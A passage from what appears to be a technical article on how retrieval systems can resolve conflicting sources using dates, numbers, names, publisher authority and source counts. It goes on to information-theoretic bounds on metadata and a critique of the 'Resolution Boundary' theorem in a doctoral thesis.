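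A system should check units before treating two numbers as conflicting. One page may list a fee of 2.50 euros an hour and another 0.50 euros for every 12 minutes, which is the same rate. Number formats can also make matching figures look different. In German text, "2.500" usually means two thousand five hundred, and figures in a table headed "in thousands" must be multiplied by 1,000. A program that misses the heading will report a conflict between 4,200 in the table and 4.2 million elsewhere, although the amounts are the same.

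Rounding needs a tolerance. If a writer has rounded a number to a certain digit, the true value lies within half a unit of that digit. So "4.2 million" stands for anything from 4.15 to 4.25 million, and it is compatible with 4,187,350. Two figures conflict only if their ranges don't overlap:

$$|x_1 - x_2| > \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1 + u_2),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two figures and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the sizes of their last stated digits. For 2.00 and 2.50 euros the difference is 0.50 and the tolerance is 0.01, so they conflict. For "2 euros" and "2.50 euros" the tolerance rises to 0.505, and the test finds no conflict. That is a mistake, because people usually state parking fees exactly. The test assumes that the writer rounded, and the digits alone don't show whether that is true.

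Most business figures depend on the reporting period. A company's revenue for the second quarter and for the first half of the year are different facts, and a "2025" figure may cover a financial year that ended in March. One question in DRQA asks for a grocer's food waste reduction rate "as of Q2 2024", so a correct figure for any other quarter would be a wrong answer. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2012), a study of stock and flight data on many websites, found that stock sites often disagreed because they used the same heading for different quantities. For example, some gave a quarterly dividend and others a yearly one. No site had made an error, and comparing the numbers or counting the sites would not have helped.

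Restated accounts are harder because both figures can come from the same company and cover the same period. Suppose a company reports revenue of 80 million euros for 2024. A year later it sells a division, and its 2025 report gives 65 million for 2024 so that readers can compare the two years without that division. The recency rule picks 65 million, which is right for comparing 2024 with 2025 but wrong for finding how much the company took in during 2024. If the company had lowered the figure because it found an accounting error, 65 million would be right for both. The numbers and dates would be the same in either case, so a system would need the footnote explaining the change to tell them apart.

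A third number can sometimes settle which of two conflicting values is right. If a page gives an example in which three hours cost 7.50 euros, that supports a fee of 2.50 an hour. A fee of 250 euros an hour is almost certainly missing a decimal point. Averaging can be sensible when two sources estimate the same uncertain quantity, as two opinion polls do. But these cases are uncommon, and the two parking fees aren't one of them.

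### Names

Names are most useful for showing that passages that seem to conflict are about different things. A program finds the people, places and organisations in each passage and tries to match each one to a single entry in a reference list, so that "Paris, Texas" and "Paris, France" get different entries.

A standard example comes from RAMDocs, a benchmark by Wang, Prasad and colleagues whose 500 questions have 2.2 valid answers on average. The question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player and another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, so the right response gives both years and says which belongs to whom. A third document gives 1998 for the basketball player, which is false. An entity label can separate the player from the professor, but it can't help choose between 1963 and 1998, because both have the same label.

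Comparing entity labels is reliable only if different labels refer to different things and the same label always refers to the same thing. Mumbai and Bombay are one city, so a program that treats them as two will miss a real conflict between statements about it. A news article may also write "Siemens" when it means Siemens Energy, which has been a separate company since 2020. A program that gives both companies the same label will report a conflict between two revenue figures that are each correct. The same error occurs with the parking zones, since both pages name the same city.

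Retrieved pages can also disagree about a name, such as who is president. Comparing the names helps a program detect the conflict, once it has allowed for different spellings and nicknames. It then needs another signal, such as the year of each statement, to resolve the conflict. Dates won't help when sources disagree about who invented something or who wrote an anonymous book.

### Who published it

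The authority signal ranks sources by publisher. A program looks up the web address or the publisher's name in a list. Some lists are only a few lines long, such as one that puts government addresses first. Others rate thousands of outlets, such as the list from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers score news organisations for accuracy and political slant.

The rule assumes that a generally reliable source is reliable on the question at hand. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) mentions a 1951 study in which American readers found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Authority can also conflict with recency. If the city's page still lists the 2022 fee and a resident posted a photo of the new sign in 2025, the more authoritative source is wrong. A source label also may not identify where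 a claim came from, because a respected newspaper may be quoting someone else's figure.

Language models already have preferences of this kind. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in one attribute of an invented person, building or company, and attributed each table to an invented source. Eleven of the models trusted both government agencies and newspapers more than individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The two tables in each pair were equally plausible, so the results don't measure how often the preferred source is right.

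A model can identify the more reliable source without using that information to choose between conflicting claims. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 scenarios in which two sources disagree. In one test, the first source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the second in 4 of 8. When asked which source had the better record, Qwen3.8-27B answered correctly 99.5% of the time, but its choice between the claims never changed when the researchers swapped the records. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time, and GPT-5.4 did so in about 6% of cases. Adding an explicit rule for weighing the evidence to a structured list of the facts made two other Qwen models 39 and 47 points more responsive. A developer who wants source records to affect a model's choices should therefore put such a rule in the prompt or in code.

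Instructions can also reduce the influence of a label. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that judge the credibility of news articles from images, telling a model to ignore the outlet and weigh only the evidence cut the outlet's influence by 89%. The same kind of instruction failed for collection dates in the study by Oh and colleagues, so such instructions are worth testing for each signal and model.

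### What source information added in CONFACT

The most direct test of authority on real disagreements is CONFACT, by Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They turned claims that professional fact-checkers had already ruled on into yes/no questions and retrieved ten web pages for each. GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting pages for 611 claims, and people confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. For example, an Iranian news agency reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had left the French national team over remarks by President Macron, while the BBC reported Pogba's denial.

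The researchers tried several ways of using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. They removed pages from unreliable outlets, moved passages from credible outlets up the ranking, or put a description of the outlet next to each passage the model read. The table gives the accuracy on the 611 claims. The right answer was "no" for 486 of them, so always answering "no" would score 79.5%.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
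|---|---|---|---|
| No source information | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Unreliable outlets removed | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Credible outlets ranked higher | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Outlet described next to each passage | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| Majority vote over passages | 79.9% | 79.7% | 79.5% |

Describing the outlet helped every model, but only by 0.8 to 2.3 points. Ranking credible outlets higher made all three models worse, which Ge and colleagues attribute to credible pages that were less relevant to the claim. Majority vote answered "no" almost every time, so although it looks best, its balanced score, which counts "yes" and "no" questions equally, was only about 46 out of 100.

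The researchers call the improvement from source information significant, and some combinations with step-by-step reasoning did better on the balanced score. But hardly any method was more accurate than always answering "no", and the models date from 2024. The task itself may be part of the difficulty, since four researchers who checked claims by hand were right about half the time, with or without the outlet ratings. They also trusted about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as unreliable.

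### How many sources agree

The simplest way to choose among several sources is to count how many give each value and take the most common one. This works if the sources are right more often than not and make mistakes independently. Suppose three sources each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes/no question. At least two of them are right with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$, so the majority is more reliable than any single source. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. If two of the three copied their answer from the third, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as the source they copied.

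Database researchers worked on this problem long before language models, under the names data fusion and truth discovery. They wanted to merge tables from many websites that gave different values for the same item. Yin, Han and Yu (2007), in *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web*, used the fact that trustworthy sites tend to give correct values and correct values tend to come from trustworthy sites. Their method, TruthFinder, starts by giving every site the same trust $t$. It then computes the confidence in each value from the sites that give it,

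$$s = 1 - \prod_i (1 - t_i),$$

resets each site's trust to the average confidence in its values, and repeats until the numbers settle. On author lists from online bookshops, it was right for about 95% of a sample of books, compared with about 71% for a plain majority.

The formula assumes that the sites are independent, so copying inflates the result. Three sites with a trust of 0.6 give a value a confidence of $1 - 0.4^3 \approx 0.94$, which is higher than the confidence of a different value from one site with a trust of 0.9. If the three sites all copied one original, the confidence should be 0.6 and the other value should be chosen. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava, 2009) shows how to detect copying from the values alone. Each fact has one true value and many possible false ones, so two sites that share unusual mistakes have probably copied.

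How much these methods gain over a simple count depends on the data. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, the most common value was right for about 91% of the stock items and 86% of the flight items. The best of the more elaborate methods reached about 93% on stocks and 94% on flights, where the top method discounted copied values. Accuracy is likely to be lower on retrieved text. The older systems worked on tables in which each site covered hundreds of items, which is enough to estimate its reliability. A retrieval system may retrieve five passages from five sites it has never used before, and it must first work out whether they are about the same fact.

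Repetition affects language models even when it adds no new source. Schuster and colleagues showed their models one table from a government agency and two identical tables from one social media account. All 13 models preferred the social media version, although they had favoured the government's before the repetition. Listing two accounts in the heading of a single table barely shifted their preferences, which suggests that the models were reacting to the repeated text, not the number of sources. Telling them that repetition shouldn't matter helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. Training one small model to answer the same way with and without repetition, and prompting it to consider credibility, cut the effect by up to 79%.

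Models do better when the prompt spells out where each report came from. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, Qwen3.5-27B changed its choice by 5.7 points when a second person passed on the same observation, but by 58.7 points when the second person had an independent one. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol also gave an independent observation much more weight than a relayed one. However, the web pages a retrieval system finds seldom include a note about who copied whom. A program can find pages with nearly identical wording with little computation and count them as one source. But a travel site that rewrites the city's old notice in its own words will still count as a second source unless someone reads both texts and traces the fee to its origin.

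## Measuring how much metadata says about the right answer

Dates, publishers and counts of agreeing sources each settle some conflicts and leave others open. Information theory can measure, in bits, how much these signals together reduce uncertainty about the right answer. That number limits how often a rule based on the signals can be right, but only loosely, and two collections with the same number can need quite different treatment. The worked examples below use invented collections, and their figures are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published studies.

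### Uncertainty in bits

Suppose two passages disagree and exactly one of them is right. Let $R$ be the unknown, with two possible values: passage 1 is right, or passage 2 is right. Learning that something with probability $p$ has happened provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information. That is 1 bit for a fair coin toss, 2 bits for a one-in-four chance and nothing for a certainty. The entropy of $R$ is the average over its outcomes. If passage 1 is right with probability $p$, then

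$$H(R) = h(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

This function is 1 bit at 50% accuracy and falls slowly at first. It is 0.81 bits at 75%, 0.50 at 89%, 0.29 at 95%, and zero at 100%. So a signal that is right 75% of the time removes only 0.19 bits of uncertainty.

Let $M$ stand for the cheap signals, such as which passage is newer and who published each one. Every value $m$ of these signals leaves some probability $p_m$ that passage 1 is right, and so some remaining uncertainty $h(p_m)$. The conditional entropy is the average of what remains:

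$$H(R \mid M) = \sum_m P(m)\,h(p_m).$$

The metadata information is the difference between the uncertainty before and after looking at the signals:

$$I_{\text{meta}} = H(R) - H(R \mid M).$$

$I_{\text{meta}}$ is the mutual information between $R$ and $M$. If the passages come in random order and the newer one is right 89% of the time, the uncertainty about which is right is 1 bit before seeing the dates and 0.50 bits after, so $I_{\text{meta}}$ is 0.50 bits.

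The assumption that exactly one passage is right fails in the zone variant of the parking example, where both are right. Adding "both are right" as a third outcome raises the maximum entropy to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

### From bits to errors

A user cares about wrong answers, not bits. The best possible rule looks at the signals and picks whichever passage they make more probable. For signals $m$ it errs with probability $q_m = \min(p_m, 1-p_m)$, and the average of $q_m$ over all conflicts is the Bayes error $e$. Two inequalities connect it to the conditional entropy:

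$$h(e) \ge H(R \mid M) \qquad \text{and} \qquad e \le \tfrac{1}{2}H(R \mid M).$$

Both follow from the shape of $h$, which rises from 0 at $q = 0$ to 1 at $q = 0.5$ in an arch above the straight line between those points. So $h(q_m) \ge 2q_m$ for every value of the signals. Averaging both sides gives $H(R \mid M) \ge 2e$, so the error $e$ is at most $H(R \mid M)/2$. Hellman and Raviv (1970) proved this limit the same way in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, and it is often named after them, although Hu and Xing (2012), in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications*, trace it to a 1965 paper by Kovalevskij.

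Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, gives a lower limit on the error. Because the curve of $h$ bends downwards, the average of its heights at several points can't exceed its height at the average point. Here the average height is the conditional entropy $H(R \mid M)$ and the average point is $e$, so $H(R \mid M) \le h(e)$. The lower limit is the $e$ below 50% at which $h(e)$ equals $H(R \mid M)$.

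With $H(R) = 1$ bit, the two limits give these ranges.

| $I_{\text{meta}}$ (bits) | Lowest possible Bayes error | Highest possible Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 37.5% |
| 0.50 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

At the ends of the table, $I_{\text{meta}}$ determines the error exactly. In the middle, one collection can have more than twice the error of another with the same $I_{\text{meta}}$. *The Deterministic Horizon* places a sharp threshold at the middle row, separating conflicts that metadata can resolve from those it can't.

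The upper limit applies to signals with any number of values. Hu and Xing derive a tighter limit for signals with only two values, such as "passage 1 is newer" and "passage 2 is newer". For half a bit and two equally likely outcomes, this limit is about 15% instead of 25%. Reaching 25% requires at least a third value, such as "no dates available", that marks the conflicts where both answers are equally likely.

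More outcomes widen the range of possible Bayes errors. With $k$ outcomes, Fano's inequality becomes $h(e) + e\log_2(k-1) \ge H(R \mid M)$. If "both are right" is a third outcome and half a bit of uncertainty remains, the Bayes error lies between about 8% and 25%. Santhi and Vardy, in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*, point out that the half-entropy limit stops being useful when many answers are possible. With eight equally likely answers, that limit is 150%. Their replacement, $1 - 2^{-H(R \mid M)}$, gives 87.5%, which is exactly the error rate of guessing among eight answers.

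### Two collections with the same half bit

*Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability* (Feder and Merhav, 1994) shows that both ends of the range can occur. The error is lowest when every observation leaves the same odds, and highest when some observations determine the answer and the rest leave even odds. Two invented collections, each with 1,000 parking-fee conflicts, illustrate this.

In 500 of the conflicts in case A, both pages state when their fee took effect, and those dates always identify the right page. In the other 500, neither page has a date and each is equally likely to be right. The average remaining uncertainty is $\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5$ bits. A system that guesses on the undated half gets 250 conflicts wrong on average, an error rate of 25%.

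In case B, every page has a date and the newer page is right in 89% of conflicts, but nothing shows which conflicts are the exceptions. The remaining uncertainty is $h(0.11)$, again 0.5 bits, but the recency rule gets only 110 conflicts wrong, an error rate of 11%.

B has fewer errors, but A is the better collection once the system can escalate, or pass some conflicts to full verification. Suppose, unrealistically, that the verifier is never wrong. In case A, the system sends it the 500 undated conflicts and has no errors left. In case B, any 500 conflicts contain about 55 of the errors, so about 55 remain, and the system can do no better than choose at random which conflicts to send.

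Most real collections probably fall between these extremes. In case C, the newer page is right in 99% of 400 conflicts, 85% of another 300 and 60% of the last 300, and the system can tell from the signals which group a conflict belongs to. Its $I_{\text{meta}}$ is 0.49 bits, about the same as in A and B. The table gives the number of wrong answers that remain after the system sends its least certain conflicts to the perfect verifier.

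| Conflicts sent to the verifier | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 110 | 169 |
| 200 | 150 | 88 | 89 |
| 400 | 50 | 66 | 34 |
| 500 | 0 | 55 | 19 |

Case B has the fewest errors before escalation and the most after it. Variation in confidence between conflicts makes escalation worthwhile, and an average such as $I_{\text{meta}}$ doesn't capture that variation.

A variation on case A separates the two. Suppose every page has a date, the newer page is always right in half of the conflicts and right by chance in the other half, and no signal reveals which half a conflict is in. Based on the metadata alone, the newer page then has a 75% chance of being right in each conflict, and $I_{\text{meta}}$ falls from 0.50 to 0.19 bits. Without a verifier, there are still 250 errors. The lost 0.31 bits were information about which conflicts are uncertain. That information doesn't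 improve any answer by itself, but without it, sending 500 conflicts to the verifier leaves 125 errors instead of none.

Research on selective prediction, in which a model answers only some cases and declines or passes on the rest, supports the same point. In its review of that work, *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) gives the core intuition that abstaining improves reliability when the system can rank cases by how likely it is to be right. In case B, the system reports 89% confidence and is right 89% of the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence doesn't help it choose what to escalate. Recalibration wouldn't help, because *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that methods such as temperature scaling, which adjust a model's stated confidence without changing the order of the cases, don't improve the ranking.

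Even a good ranking can't remove every error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the shortfall of selective classifiers into five parts, including ranking error and "Bayes noise", the uncertainty that remains given the available signals. All 110 errors in case B come from Bayes noise, so improving the ranking would not reduce them.

Hellman and Raviv also considered a rule that declines to decide whenever its confidence is below some level $t$. They showed that the share of all cases decided wrongly is then at most

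$$\frac{1-t}{h(1-t)}\,H(R \mid M).$$

With a required confidence of 90% and half a bit of entropy remaining, the limit is about 107 wrong answers per 1,000 conflicts, down from 250 under the general limit. But the entropy doesn't determine how many conflicts the rule declines. The rule declines 500 in case A and all 1,000 in case B, where the 89% confidence is just below the required 90%.

### What a better module can and cannot extract

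If the metadata leaves a 25% error, a developer may be tempted to replace the simple rule with a larger model that reads the same metadata. The data-processing inequality shows why this can't work. When a module's output $Z$ depends on $R$ only through $M$,

$$I(R; Z) \le I(R; M).$$

Processing metadata cannot add information about which passage is right. In case A, any program that reads only the metadata gets at least 250 conflicts wrong on average, whatever its size, training or reasoning time. Likewise, in a chain of modules, once one step has reduced the dates to "newer" and "older", no later step can recover how far apart they were.

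The condition that the output depends on $R$ only through $M$ is strict. A language model that receives two dates and the name of a city may have learned the city's parking fee in training. Its memory is then a further source of evidence, and the limit for $M$ doesn't apply to it. Nor does the limit apply to a module that reads the passages. If $T$ is the full text, the signals and the text together provide

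$$I(R; M, T) = I(R; M) + I(R; T \mid M),$$

and the last term can be anything from zero up to all the uncertainty that the metadata left. In the repost variant of the parking example, it is large if the reposted page gives the text's original date. If the page doesn't, the term may be close to zero, and the system needs another document.

The inequality also gives only an upper limit, and a particular module may extract much less information than the metadata contains. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with intercepted encrypted messages, which in Shannon's theory have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are worthless to anyone who can't decrypt them. The paper therefore measures information relative to what a given family of models can compute. By that measure, decryption creates usable information, so the data-processing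 inequality fails.

This is consistent with the original inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing creates no new information in Shannon's sense and only makes existing information easier to use. For example, a small classifier that receives "3 March 2025" and "2025-02-28" as raw text may choose badly, then improve when a line of code adds that the first page is three days newer, even though that fact was already implicit in $M$. So when a small module does poorly, the metadata may be uninformative or the module may be unable to use it, and it is worth trying better features before concluding that the texts are needed.

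### The same conflicts, coded three ways

$I_{\text{meta}}$ also depends on how the analyst defines $R$. But if the newer source is right in 95% of conflicts and no other signal helps, the recency rule errs 5% of the time under any definition of $R$.

If $R$ records the position of the right passage and the passages come in random order, $H(R)$ is 1 bit. Knowing the dates reduces it to $h(0.05) = 0.29$ bits, so $I_{\text{meta}}$ is 0.71 bits. But $R$ could equally record whether the newer or the older source is right. Its entropy is then 0.29 bits before the dates are known, and the dates of a particular conflict don't reduce it, because the newer source is right 95% of the time whatever the dates are. So $I_{\text{meta}}$ is zero.

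An analyst could also define $R$ as the correct value. If the fee is equally likely to be any of eight amounts and the wrong page gives one of the other seven at random, $H(R)$ is 3 bits. Seeing the two amounts in the passages removes 2 of those bits, even though the amounts give no hint about which passage to believe.

| What $R$ records | $H(R)$ | $H(R \mid M)$ | $I_{\text{meta}}$ | Bayes error |
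|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right passage | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 5% |
| Whether the newer source is right | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 5% |
| The correct value, out of eight | 3.00 | 0.29 | 2.71 | 5% |

The conditional entropy is the same in all three rows because, once the signals are known, the three definitions are different names for the same two possibilities. The starting entropy differs, so $I_{\text{meta}}$ does too. The fraction of the entropy that metadata provides is therefore 71%, zero or 90% depending on the coding, and a claim about that fraction has no fixed meaning unless it specifies the coding.

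The way answers are coded also affects measurements on real datasets. CONFACT's answers are yes or no, and "no" is right for about 80% of the claims, so the entropy is only 0.73 bits before a system looks at any source. If a test instead showed one supporting and one refuting page in random order and asked which was right, the entropy would start at 1 bit. Noticing which page refutes the claim would then count as 0.27 bits of information, although it reflects only how often claims in the dataset are false.

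The codings are all valid but measure different things. Position in random order is a sensible default because it counts everything the signals contribute. The order should be random because a search system that tends to place the right passage first would otherwise lower $H(R)$ before any metadata is considered. Coding by "the newer source is right" measures how well the remaining signals predict where the recency rule fails. Unlike position coding, it separates cases A and B, giving 0.31 bits for A and zero for B when coin tosses replace the missing dates in A.

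### Estimating the number from labelled conflicts

Calculating $I_{\text{meta}}$ requires labelled conflicts, because they are the only way to learn how often each passage is right for each combination of signals. Labelling means sampling real conflicts from the collection and establishing the right answer to each, which is in effect full verification of the sample. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even metadata that identifies the right passage perfectly will seem to provide 0.71 bits instead of 1.

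The obvious way to estimate mutual information is to replace each probability in the formula with its frequency in the sample, but this estimate is too high on average. Mutual information can't be negative, so when the true value is zero, chance patterns in a limited sample can only push the estimate up, as *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains. The same bias affects neuroscientists' measurements of how much a nerve cell's activity reveals about a stimulus, and according to *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, it can be as large as the quantity being measured.

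Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives a formula for the size of the bias. If $R$ has $r$ values, the signals have $s$ combinations and the sample contains $n$ labelled conflicts, the estimate is too high by about

$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n\ln 2} \text{ bits.}$$

Five publisher types, four bands for the gap between the dates, and two possibilities for which passage is newer give 40 combinations. With 100 labelled conflicts, the bias is about 0.28 bits, so signals unrelated to the right answer would appear to remove more than a quarter of the uncertainty. With 1,000 conflicts, the bias drops to 0.03 bits. Bâ's correction subtracts this amount from the estimate, but the formula is an approximation for large samples, and the real bias is larger with only two or three conflicts per combination.

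Finer signals make the overestimate worse. If $M$ includes exact web addresses and dates, nearly every conflict in the sample has a unique combination of signals. Each combination then appears to predict the right answer perfectly, and the estimate equals the whole entropy of $R$. Grouping the signals into a few broad classes avoids this, but it can discard real information and cannot add any.

An error rate is easier to measure. A developer can fix a rule in advance, such as "believe the newer source", and count its mistakes on labelled conflicts. If it gets 110 of 1,000 wrong, its true error is 11%, give or take about 2 percentage points, however many signals the collection has. Hu and Xing note that Fano's inequality holds for any rule, not just the best one. An 11% error therefore implies that the metadata leaves at most about half a bit of uncertainty about the right answer, and that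 $I_{\text{meta}}$ is at least half a bit under position coding.

Case B and a collection with a more useful spread can have the same overall error rate, so the developer has to count mistakes separately for groups of conflicts, such as those with and without dates on both pages. Smaller groups give less precise estimates. In a group of 200 conflicts, an error rate of 11% is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way, which is still clearly below the 50% error rate of the undated half in case A.

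## Is there a sharp threshold? The Resolution Boundary theorem

When easily checked signals such as dates, numbers and names remove half of a one-bit uncertainty, the best rule based on them errs between 11% and 25% of the time, and nothing changes abruptly at that point. The Resolution Boundary theorem in Dongxin Guo's doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, *The Deterministic Horizon*, nevertheless places a sharp threshold there. If the theorem held, a developer could measure one quantity and know whether those signals are enough to resolve a conflict.

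Guo's thesis aims to turn the limits of AI systems into sixteen design rules. Each has a boundary that developers are supposed to be able to compute, a penalty for being on the wrong side, and an instruction for what to build there. Such a rule needs a definite boundary, so a gradual change from easy to hard conflicts would fit it badly.

The theorem, the proof and the measurements below are Guo's. The counterexamples, overall accuracies and recalculated savings are new calculations from the definitions in the previous section and Guo's figures.

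### What the theorem claims

Two sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ disagree about a claim $c$. Guo defines $I_{\text{meta}}$ as the mutual information between the metadata and the correct resolution, and counts dates, numerical values and entity labels as metadata. The threshold is half the entropy, $H(c)/2$. The theorem makes three claims:

- If $I_{\text{meta}} \ge H(c)/2$, the conflict is shallow, and a small module comes within 0.7 percentage points of explicit verification by a language model that reads the sources in full.
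- If $I_{\text{meta}} < H(c)/2$, the conflict is deep, and the small module does at least 9 points worse, whatever its capacity.
- The boundary is discrete, with no gradual transition.

The intuition is that conflicts come in two classes. Guo argues that a small module can resolve temporal and numerical conflicts from metadata, because a timestamp shows which source is newer and a program can compare two numbers. Entity and semantic conflicts require an understanding of meaning that the metadata don't contain, so no module can resolve them from metadata alone.

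Guo's running example is an assistant for financial regulation. A regulator asks whether a certain clause applies to cross-border swaps after 2024, and the assistant retrieves a 2022 text and its 2024 revision. Guo classifies the conflict as temporal and therefore shallow, so the lightweight module handles it. This example has the same weakness as the fee rise in the parking example. If the revision exempts swaps that firms signed before 2024, the assistant can't tell from the timestamps.

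Guo cautions that the theorem applies to populations of conflicts, so the routing rule can do well on average while sending some individual conflicts the wrong way. The 9 points are also a minimum, and the gap may be larger for conflicts that involve three or more entities. Most importantly, Guo concedes that the discreteness comes from the four-type taxonomy and isn't a mathematical jump. A fifth type between the two classes would make the boundary gradual, and Guo doesn't rule one out. This undercuts most of the third claim, since any taxonomy looks discrete once someone has sorted its labels into two groups.

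### The routing system and its scores

The system that Guo builds on the theorem first detects conflicts with an NLI classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, which flags two passages when their contradiction score exceeds 0.7. The classifier's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, is 86.4%, versus 71.8% for comparing embeddings and 62.3% for counting shared words.

A small classifier with 8 million parameters then routes each flagged conflict, sending shallow ones to "latent refinement" and deep ones to a language model with the full context. Guo calls this classifier the latent conflict refiner, a name that would better suit the module that resolves shallow conflicts, so it is unclear whether one model both routes conflicts and resolves the shallow ones.

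It is also unclear how the classifier applies the threshold. Guo describes $I_{\text{meta}}$ as computable from metadata features, but it depends on how often each source is right, and measuring that requires labelled conflicts. The thesis gives no method for estimating $I_{\text{meta}}$ for a single conflict. The router probably predicts the conflict type instead, since Guo's design rule is to classify conflicts before routing them.

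Of Guo's cases, 46.2% are shallow conflicts (28.3% temporal and 17.9% numerical) and 53.8% are deep (31.5% entity and 22.3% semantic). The table shows how often each method was right.

| Conflicts | Share | Latent refinement | Explicit verification | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 46.2% | 72.4% | 73.1% | 0.7 |
| Deep | 53.8% | 58.7% | 67.9% | 9.2 |

Latent refinement needed 6% as many tokens as verification by self-consistency, which usually means sampling several answers from a model and taking the most common one.

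The gap on deep conflicts is too large for chance to explain (p < 0.001). On shallow conflicts the gap is 0.7 points (p = 0.42), which chance would often produce between two equally good methods. The methods may still differ, though. If the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the refiner could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 point ahead to 2.4 points behind. Even a 2.4-point gap is far smaller than the 9.2-point gap on deep conflicts, so the difference between shallow and deep conflicts is probably real for this module and this verifier.

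Guo doesn't name the language model that did the verifying, give the number of test conflicts behind the accuracy figures, or explain how the refiner learned its task. None of the 197 bibliography entries is a separate paper on these experiments, and there appears to be no other publication of them. Other researchers would therefore have trouble repeating the comparison.

### The proof in five steps

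The main text of *The Deterministic Horizon* has a short proof sketch. According to the sketch, the lower bound on the error "grows unboundedly" below the threshold, which is impossible because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The appendix has a fuller proof in five steps.

| Step | Guo's argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Definition | $I_{\text{meta}}$ is $H(c)$ minus the entropy that remains once the metadata are known |
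| 2. Threshold | The error of any metadata-only method is at least $1 - I_{\text{meta}}/H(c)$, which makes $H(c)/2$ the dividing line |
| 3. Types | $I_{\text{meta}}$ is close to $H(c)$ for temporal and numerical conflicts and close to zero for entity and semantic ones |
| 4. Impossibility | On entity and semantic conflicts, no metadata-only method can get its error below 50% |
| 5. Discreteness | Across 12,000 conflicts, the values of $I_{\text{meta}}$ cluster at the two extremes |

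### The definition and its symbol

The definition is standard if $c$ in $H(c)$ stands for the unknown resolution, which the metadata are supposed to reveal. But $c$ is the claim in dispute in the theorem and the context of the dispute in the appendix. The low-compute method in the appendix even receives $c$ as an input, which would leave nothing to resolve if $c$ were the answer. Guo nevertheless writes in the notes on notation that "within any single section, each symbol has exactly one meaning".

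The slip matters because the threshold is a fraction of $H(c)$, and the codings in the previous section showed that this fraction changes with the meaning of $c$. If $c$ is the true parking fee out of eight equally likely amounts, the two amounts on the pages provide 2 of the 3 bits. Guo counts numerical values as metadata, so the conflict is shallow, even when nothing indicates which page to believe and no available method beats a coin toss.

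Conflicts can also be wrongly classed as deep. If $c$ records whether the newer source is right, the dates may provide no information about $c$, so every conflict counts as deep even where the recency rule errs only 5% of the time.

The theorem is most worth testing when $c$ records which of two passages is right, the passages come in random order, and $H(c)$ is 1 bit. The checks below use that interpretation.

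### The error bound

The proof rests on the inequality

$$\text{error} \ge \frac{H(c \mid \text{metadata})}{H(c)} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{meta}}}{H(c)},$$

which is false. Take a signal that is right 80% of the time, with the same confidence in every conflict. It leaves $h(0.2) = 0.72$ bits of uncertainty, so $I_{\text{meta}}$ is 0.28 bits. The inequality puts the error at 72% or more, but the signal errs 20% of the time.

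The result is even stranger when the metadata provide no information, because the inequality then requires every answer to be wrong, although a coin toss is right half the time. A method that was always wrong would be as good as a perfect one, since a developer could reverse its answers.

The formula looks like Fano's inequality with a term missing. When $k$ outcomes are equally likely, a common simplified form is

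$$\text{error} \ge 1 - \frac{I_{\text{meta}} + 1}{\log_2 k}.$$

Guo uses a version with the "+1" in another proof in the same thesis, about learning from people's preferences. With two outcomes, $\log_2 k = 1$, so the right-hand side of the correct bound is $-I_{\text{meta}}$. This is never positive, so the bound gives no information about the error. For a choice between two sources, the theorem therefore gives a positive lower bound only because it omits the "+1".

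The term matters less when there are many possible outcomes. With 1,024 equally likely answers, $H(c)$ is 10 bits, and metadata that provide 5 of those bits leave an error rate of at least 40%. A floor near 50% is therefore reasonable when a system must find one answer among thousands, but choosing between two retrieved passages is much easier.

### From the bound to the threshold

Even if the inequality held, it would not give the threshold. Guo concludes that above $H(c)/2$ the error is at most 50%, but the inequality only sets a lower limit on the error, which can't show that the error is small. The conclusion is still true, because a coin toss achieves 50% on any choice between two options, however little the metadata reveal.

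Guo then appeals to boosting to bring this 50% down to an "arbitrarily low" error. Boosting is a way of training many simple rules in turn, with each new rule concentrating on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and letting them vote. It has three requirements that the argument doesn't meet:

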